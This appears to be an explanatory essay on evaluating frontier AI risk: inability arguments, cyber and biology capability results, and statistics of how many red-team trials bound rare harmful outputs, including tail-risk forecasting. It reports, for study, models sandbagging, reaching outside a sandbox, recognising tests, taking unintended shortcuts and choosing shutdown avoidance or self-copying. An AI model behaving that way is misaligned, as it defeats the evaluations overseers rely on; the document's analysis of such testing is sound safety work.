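OpenAI published the results of four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model came close to the maximum useful score on one and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but didn't explain why these results showed that o3 couldn't already do so. In cybersecurity, the company judged that its models couldn't sufficiently succeed at professional-level hacking puzzles. One model, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the puzzles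 without using the internet, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient.

Neither score proves that a model was dangerous, since solving puzzles is much easier than attacking a defended company. But the scores aren't evidence of safety either, and readers needed to know why OpenAI thought they were.

OpenAI's later cybersecurity reports are better because they give reasons that readers can dispute. The November 2025 card identifies three skills that serious past attacks required: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It pairs each skill with a test, describes what each test misses, and explains that a model must excel at all three before it can count as having "High" capability. OpenAI put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level partly because even occasional mistakes would be a problem in a large operation. Anthropic,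 by contrast, put less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall risk assessments from February 2026, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

### The inability argument

Developers may not need to find a model's limit, which is a good reply to the complaint that tests can't find it. The inability argument is that if a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, even with all the help evaluators can give it, the dangerous task is probably well beyond its ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument's general structure, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a version for hacking that has five main steps.

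1. *Find the easiest routes to serious harm.* Goemans and colleagues consider a technically minded person with no hacking expertise who attacks critical national infrastructure. The evaluators must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of such routes.
2. *Choose safe stand-in tasks.* Anyone capable of the attack should be able to do these too. Evaluators therefore need to know how real novices and apprentices score on them.
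3. *Show that the model fails them after heavy elicitation.* For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until accidental failures disappear and further work brings little.
4. *Show that the elicitation would have revealed the ability.* Clymer and colleagues concede that nobody understands this step well. Training could fail because it used too few examples, or because the examples showed a method that doesn't suit the model.
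5. *Show that the model will remain incapable while people use it.* Someone may invent a better scaffold after release. The developer needs either a wide margin or a way to withdraw the model, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

The argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe is very strong when the margin is wide. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, which was so limited that a catastrophe was unlikely whatever anyone did with it. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing a test doesn't by itself set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. But if a model fails an easy task, and we know roughly how much elicitation usually improves performance, the failure can be good evidence that the model falls far short of a hard task.

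METR made a careful argument of this sort, which OpenAI summarised, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. On the existing trend, further development was unlikely to extend this to 20 hours within six months. METR thought that speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or surviving on the internet without human help, would require much more than the ability to do 20-hour tasks. It also checked that its tests weren't saturated and that sandbagging hadn't significantly affected the results.

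The model was about a factor of seven below the 20-hour mark, and there was further margin beyond that mark. Yet Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed a simulated network attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. This suggests that a developer can't expect a sevenfold margin to last long, although one success in a different field doesn't refute METR's forecast or show that Mythos Preview could do the much harder things METR was worried about.

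### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted inability arguments would fail over the next year. Clymer and colleagues had expected these arguments to stop working eventually. An AI that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

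In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card* put that model below High capability in cybersecurity, which roughly means being able to automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI came to a different conclusion over the next three models in the series. The scores below are for Cyber Range, which consists of 15 simulated network attacks, and CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities in web applications.

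| Date | Model | Cyber Range | CVE-Bench | OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60% | – | Not High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 87% | Not High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 90% | Treated as High |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* describes that model as very capable but not High. Two months later, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High either, but it could no longer rule out the possibility because the model had passed the thresholds on all three tests. The company therefore applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

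The verdict changed more sharply than some of the scores. OpenAI thought GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough, and it tests consistency with CVE-Bench. If both models attempted the 34 challenges three times, the gap between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. The Cyber Range results show a clearer improvement. They also show how a stand-in task can fail to test the intended skill. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex got the password it needed from an exposed logging service instead of cracking the encryption as the designers had intended.

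GPT-5.3-Codex still solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer and more complicated attacks. OpenAI could have used that failure to make a new but weaker inability argument. As evaluators make their tasks harder to keep ahead of the models, the tasks come closer to real attacks, so failing them leaves a smaller margin of safety.

Other tests were also becoming too easy. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the hacking benchmark Cybench when it had 30 tries at each task, and quotes Anthropic as writing that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. The change had come earlier in biology, where Anthropic could not rule out in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 gave enough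 help with weapons to need stronger protections.

A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can no longer use its simplest argument for safety, that the model is unable to cause the harm. It now has to show that filters, monitoring and other safeguards would work. The finding doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. The inability argument can also still hold in one field after it has failed in another. For example, OpenAI still ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

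### What would show that an upper bound had been found

A score that stops rising as a model gets more computing power would be a good start. AISI is trying to identify the smallest useful computing budget for a test by checking whether more computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks. However, the plateau has to be well below the maximum score, because scores also level off when little of the test is left to complete. In AISI's 20-hour exercise, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off, but Sonnet had probably reached its limit, while Mythos had completed most of the exercise. The test's own restrictions, such as a cap on the number of steps, can also cause a plateau, so evaluators should check whether it changes when they alter the scaffold or train the model on the tasks.

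Performance on many hacking tasks may not plateau as the token limit rises. AISI found that each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points. If there is no plateau, an upper bound on performance has to specify the amount spent per attempt. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at $10 a run, and each doubling adds four percentage points. Reaching 70% would take ten doublings, or about $10,000 a run. A developer could then claim that the model is unreliable for anyone who can't spend that much, at least until computing gets cheaper or somebody finds a better method.

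Evaluators could also check their own ability to find hidden skills. One team could take a model known to be good at hacking, train it to fail hacking tests, and hand it to a second team that doesn't know what was done. If the second team regularly recovered the model's full ability, its failure to find much hacking ability in a new model would be stronger evidence that the new model has little.

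The most convincing evidence would be a record of how well past evaluation results had held up. A different team could retest each model a year after release, using the best tools then available. If the new score was rarely more than ten points higher, a developer could reasonably rely on a 30-point margin against misuse. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% would have been an obvious reason not to do so in 2024. Even a good record would be less reassuring for a model acting on its own, because the record would cover only the methods people had thought to try.

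## How many tests it takes to bound a rare failure or to compare two models

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause some harm, it has to argue that the model, with its safeguards, will cause that harm rarely enough. Part of that argument is calculating how many trials the developer needs for a given harm rate and level of confidence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

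(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the bound of 3 in 10,000 for the hypothetical poison test. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. If the test finds one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Under this rule, a popular product that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses takes about 3 billion independent trials, all without a failure. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so 3 billion would cost $30 billion. Chat prompts cost far less, but a person or a program would still have to judge 3 billion replies.

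"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below the bound. To calculate the chance that this model is unsafe, one also needs to know how common unsafe models are.

### How the base rate changes the conclusion

Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

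odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a test with no failures is the chance that an unsafe model would produce that result divided by the chance that a safe model would. Suppose unsafe models fail once in 1,000 requests on average and safe ones once in 100,000. An unsafe model has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure, and a safe one has about a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.05, so seeing no failures in 3,000 requests divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 20.

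| Share of such models that are unsafe | Chance that this one is unsafe after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 32% |

A developer whose training method almost always works could reasonably release the model after this test. But if the method usually goes wrong, a model with the same clean result still has a one in three chance of being unsafe. For a new kind of model, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

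### What a clean result can support

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to work out before a test what a clean result would be worth. Kaur's main examples compare two possibilities: the harm rate is *p*, which is too high, or it is half that, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean trials is then

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

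AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 requests. If the question is whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run with no failures has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, so it cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. The test is then hardly worth running, because someone who thought the two rates equally likely would only lower their probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

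Kaur turns the formula round to give the number of clean trials that each kind of claim requires.

| What the clean result shows | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
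| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough to support every claim in the first column and the weakest claim in the second, but no others. A developer can report an upper bound on the failure rate for a test of any size. For a run on AdvBench with no failures, that bound is about one in 174, and Kaur thinks developers should publish it instead of only saying that they saw no harmful output.

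How far a test must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule is to multiply the odds before the test by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the odds to fall a hundredfold. If only one such model in 100 were unsafe, the same regulator could release the model almost without testing. For a possible catastrophe, the ratio would be far higher than 100, and the test would need more trials.

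Any budget also implies a boundary rate, below which even a clean result can't achieve the required change in the odds. If a developer can afford at most *N* trials and wants the odds to fall by a factor of *F*, the boundary is at about

*p* ≈ 2 × ln *F* / *N*

With 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates.

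Setting the acceptable model's failure rate at half the other's, rather than at zero, only doubles the number of trials, even though such similar rates are harder to tell apart.

The budget of 100,000 trials is easier to dispute. People made 5.7 million attempts in Gray Swan's competition in November 2026, though those were far from independent. A budget of 10 million would lower the boundary to about 1.4 in 10 million, which is still more than 100 times too high for a one-in-a-billion claim.

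Bigger tests also make the judge's accuracy more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing two decades of research on software reliability in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which made doubts about whether the test could recognise a failure more important. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a test of 10 million produces about 1,000 false alarms. People can check those by hand, but they can't check the other 9,999,000 replies for harm that the judge missed.

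### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Under Kaur's formula, with 520 trials, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the rate in question is about 1.3 in 1,000. For rarer harms, the failure is stronger evidence. At a rate of one in 100,000, a clean result changes the odds by less than 1%, while one failure nearly doubles them.

For more common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence. At 1%, this is partly because a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure suggests that the true rate is lower, and no failures suggests it more strongly. Kaur's finding therefore doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can cancel out a discovered failure.

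It also applies only to questions about how often something happens. If the question is whether a model can produce a working recipe for a nerve agent at all, one confirmed recipe is enough to show that it can, while 520 refusals are only weak evidence that it can't.

Kaur's results assume that the developer fixes the scoring rule in advance, that the trials are roughly independent with the same chance of failure, and that the number of trials is limited. A judge that also counts borderline replies will record more failures, which may bring a category back above the boundary, although the claim then covers borderline replies too. Kaur also took the harm rates from published estimates or assumed them. A clean result places no limit on failures from requests unlike those in the test.

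### Why a sharper test is worth more than a larger one

A benchmark of fixed prompts is inefficient for finding rare failures, because even an unsafe model answers most of the prompts safely. Suppose a team of skilled attackers spends a week trying to break each model, and succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. Failed attempts by two independent teams would divide the odds by 81, and by three teams, 729.

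The attackers' success rate alone isn't enough to judge them by. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones fails against 10% and 15% of them, respectively, so five failed attempts by such teams would be weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failed attempt by the more discriminating team. If both success rates were 90%, a failed attempt would be no evidence at all. Chouldechova and colleagues identified other problems with attack success rates.

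All these percentages are illustrative. Trials are easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial has to start over with a different person, or at least without any information from the first.

To find out how often a test catches unsafe models, developers need to run it on models they know are unsafe (positive controls), such as one deliberately trained to help with weapons or one with its refusals removed, as in Simula's audits. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

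Testing only a few known-bad models as controls leaves the detection rate uncertain. If a test catches nine out of ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 61% at 95% confidence. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean result would then cut the odds that a model is bad by a factor of only 2.3, compared with nine if the true detection rate were 90%. The controls also have to resemble the models that developers are worried about. If an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well, while the controls don't, the measured detection rate will be too high.

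The rate of false alarms is even harder to measure, because doing so requires models known to be acceptable. Developers can use an upper limit on the rate instead, which is cautious because it makes the clean result look like weaker evidence than it is.

### Similar prompts

Test suites often contain many wordings of a few requests, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula that Kaur recommends as a rough guide:

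effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 10,000 trials in the poison test were 100 requests in 100 wordings each. If *ρ* is 0.5, the developer effectively has about 198 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 1.5%. Even a *ρ* of 0.1 with families of 25 cuts the effective sample size by about 70%.

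Results with no failures contain no information about *ρ*, because they can't show whether failures would have come in clusters. A developer has to estimate *ρ* from models that do fail, such as positive controls, or assume a pessimistic value.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported sampling five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. On four of the prompts, Claude 2 gave at least one response judged worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the share of those that are bad from the published figures, because Anthropic counted only prompts.

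Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how confident an assessor can be in a system when unsure that the tests are independent. Their example is a safety system for a nuclear power station that should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessor allows a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

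This confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because an excellent system would produce an endless run of successes, but so would a bad system if its tests were all easy in the same way or its scorer couldn't recognise failures. In the most extreme case, where the tests all pass or fail together, a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 passes every test 99.99% of the time, however many tests there are.

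This is a worst case and not a reason to stop testing, but after a certain point developers would learn more by checking the test than by extending it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a few failures can let confidence keep growing where a perfect record can't. That makes sense, because catching an occasional failure shows that the test can detect failures.

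### Why comparing two models can take more tests

Comparing two models has advantages, such as errors that cancel, but it often needs a larger sample than bounding one model's harm rate. A developer needs 299 trials with no harmful responses to show with 95% confidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that the developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 7,358 altogether. That sample gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. AdvBench has only 22.6% power for the same comparison, so a developer who had halved the harm rate would fail to show it more than three times out of four.

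The contrast between 299 and 7,358 is a little unfair, because the smaller number makes no allowance for the chance that a good model will fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well below the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.07%, roughly 13 times lower than the rate the developer is trying to rule out.

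A fairer test would allow some failures. With a limit of 12 failures in about 1,950 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass about 80% of the time. The comparison still takes nearly four times as many trials, because both models must be tested and chance affects both results.

The size of the difference between two models has an even larger effect on how many scenarios testers need. By the same standards, they would need only about 20 independent scenarios per model to distinguish Mythos 5's 39% rate of reaching outside the sandbox from Mythos 5.2's 3.1%, but about 96,000 per model to distinguish Mythos 5.2's rate from Opus 5.5's 3.3%.

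Testers need fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones and look only at those where the results differ. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, about 1,350 shared prompts are enough to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%. Testers can also set the easier goal of showing that the new model is no more than one percentage point worse, which takes about 1,200 prompts per model if both have a true harm rate of 1%. They would still have to decide whether a one-point increase is acceptable.

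### What engineers already knew

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

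They also looked at a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. According to the fitted line, the program would reach the required reliability after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

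Language models are quicker to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for a flight to finish. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for a system that handles few inputs and takes little time to test. A chatbot meets only the second condition, because it handles an enormous number of inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, and a program then runs for some period without failing, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore supports even odds that the program will survive the next thousand hours, but little confidence that it will survive the next million. To conclude after a thousand hours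 that the program has even odds of lasting a million, an observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

That belief could come from the developer's record, but a short record doesn't help much. Under similar assumptions, after *n* successes in a row the chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a company had released ten safe models, the eleventh would have an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if it were just like the others. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different sources of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software didn't need to be that reliable, and mentioned British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

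In a 2011 review, researchers complained that people had often quoted their earlier work as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. This caution is useful for AI too, because the limit for a narrow classifier may be very different from the limit for an agent with a web browser.

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

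| What the developer wants to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Even that is optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known. They concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. The mileages in the injury column are much lower, which is why injury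 comparisons like Waymo's became possible long before comparisons of deaths.

### How much prior evidence helps

Kalra and Paddock's figures leave out anything a developer knew before the first mile of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes such knowledge without requiring an assessor to assign a probability to every possible death rate. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver", and the method assumes the worst case consistent with them. In this example, it assigns the remaining 10% to a death rate just above the human one, because a car that is only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of bad car to detect.

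Bayes' rule gives the number of miles required. The assessor starts 90% confident that the car is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must slightly more than double the starting odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs the odds to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

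So a strong and justified prior belief reduces the testing by a factor of four, but the hardest cases need a much larger reduction. A one-in-a-billion claim would still take about 750 million trials instead of 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification might come from a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

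Developers also change their systems during testing, so old results may no longer apply. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death before its maker updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the original car did, because the assessor no longer has a strong prior belief about the new version. A comparative claim can therefore support an absolute one, but only if the evidence for the comparison is very good.

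Earlier tests also count for less when a system moves to new surroundings. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

Developers can also release a system in stages, as supporters of safety cases propose. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft, which at first needs only enough evidence to cover a small fleet for six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for driverless cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of how likely the cars are to complete it without a failure.

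Suppose an AI model has had 10 million uses without a serious failure, and an observer knows nothing else about it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that it gets through the next million without one is 10/11, or 91%, which might be good enough for a cautious expansion. But its chance of reaching a billion uses without a serious failure is only 1%, however many small steps the developer takes. Expanding slowly limits how many people are using the model when the first failure happens, but doesn't prevent that failure.

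## Whether small tests can forecast failures at the scale of deployment

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a fail, so a refusal that was nearly a harmful answer counts the same as one that was never in doubt. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and real help on the next. Testers can estimate the chance of help even if every reply they saw was a refusal. If a few requests in a small test have a high chance of getting help, a much larger set will probably contain some with an even higher chance. A forecast that uses these estimates might cover far more requests than the test did.

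Models often refuse a harmful request once but answer it harmfully if given enough tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it had one try at each and always chose the likeliest next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

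The judge's false alarms build up over many tries, so they may explain some of the increase. But a false-alarm rate high enough to explain most of Llama's increase would have pushed Olmo's figure far above 17.9%. Most of Llama's increase is probably real, unless that rate differs greatly between the two models.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures in four steps.

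1. *Estimate a probability for each test query.* This is the chance that a random reply to the query shows the behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability.
2. *Keep the ten highest.* Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the worst queries, and ordinary queries reveal little about those.
3. *Fit a straight line.* The line relates how high a probability is to how rare such queries are.
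4. *Extend the line* to the number of queries expected in use.

For the third step, they convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then assume that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst one should score roughly what only one query in *n* exceeds. If that share is 1/*n*, the equation gives

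*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

and the forecast probability is *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. The theory doesn't guarantee that the top ten queries out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

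They use the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability of any query, and the share of queries above some threshold, such as 50%. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10 billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a million. No ordinary test of this size would show a failure.

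Under the formula, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it falls from 10 to 6, so the next values are 3.6, 2.16 and about 1.3. The fitted slope is −4.5. The last two columns keep the value at 1,000 queries fixed and change the slope by 10%.

| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of failure, as fitted | Slope 10% flatter | Slope 10% steeper |
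|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 235 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 31 |

All three columns would alarm a developer who had seen 1,000 clean replies, which is a point in favour of the method. But a 10% error in the slope is optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, chance could easily shift the slope by 30%, and the forecast for a million queries would then range from about one in 5 to one in 70.

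The answers to other questions depend more on the slope. On the fitted line, one query in about 720 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time. The flatter slope gives one in 190 million, and the steeper slope one in 2.8 billion. A service that handles a billion queries would therefore receive about five such queries on average with the flatter slope, and probably none with the steeper one.

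### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine topics involving biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing dangerous information, or a key word in it, because they could compute this in a single pass without generating replies.

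The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked most of them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 from the same pool. For forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, they reused queries to reach set sizes of up to 500,000. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest test scores, and the baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A second set of experiments concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message).

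| What they forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any misuse query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of misuse queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one misuse failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

A 47-fold error is small compared with the range of these probabilities, which are charted from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1. Larger test sets reduced the typical error in forecasts at 50,000 queries, from about 160-fold with 100 test queries to 23-fold with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail method also erred on the dangerous side less often, underestimating the worst misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

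A model can give away the same information in many different words, so the probability of one fixed sentence isn't quite what a developer wants to know. The researchers therefore also sampled at least 100 full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for the key word. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were now off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in deployment.

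A forecast is most useful when it warns that some query in deployment will usually trigger the behaviour being tested for, even though no query in the test usually did. In cases where such a query appeared, the forecast predicted it 75% of the time. That is much better than a test that gives no warning, but missing a quarter of these cases is a lot if the behaviour is catastrophic.

No forecast reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but that seems too optimistic. Going from a thousand queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and their forecast errors tended to grow with the distance extrapolated.

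### What the 2026 follow-up found

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies a built-in tendency to forecast too high as one source of error. Chance scatter among the top ten scores tends to flatten the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches a higher score at deployment scale. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the forecast score rises on average about 46% more than it should, even if the tail is straight. This bias errs on the safe side, and it is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts of the worst misuse query were too low.

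The shape of the tail can add to this bias or cancel it. The forecast is even further above the true value if very high scores are rarer than the straight line implies, but it may be too low if they are more common.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of query that is far worse than the rest. If such queries make up a share *ε* of the total, the chance that *m* test queries contain none of them while *N* deployment queries contain at least one is about

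e^(−*mε*) × (1 − e^(−*Nε*))

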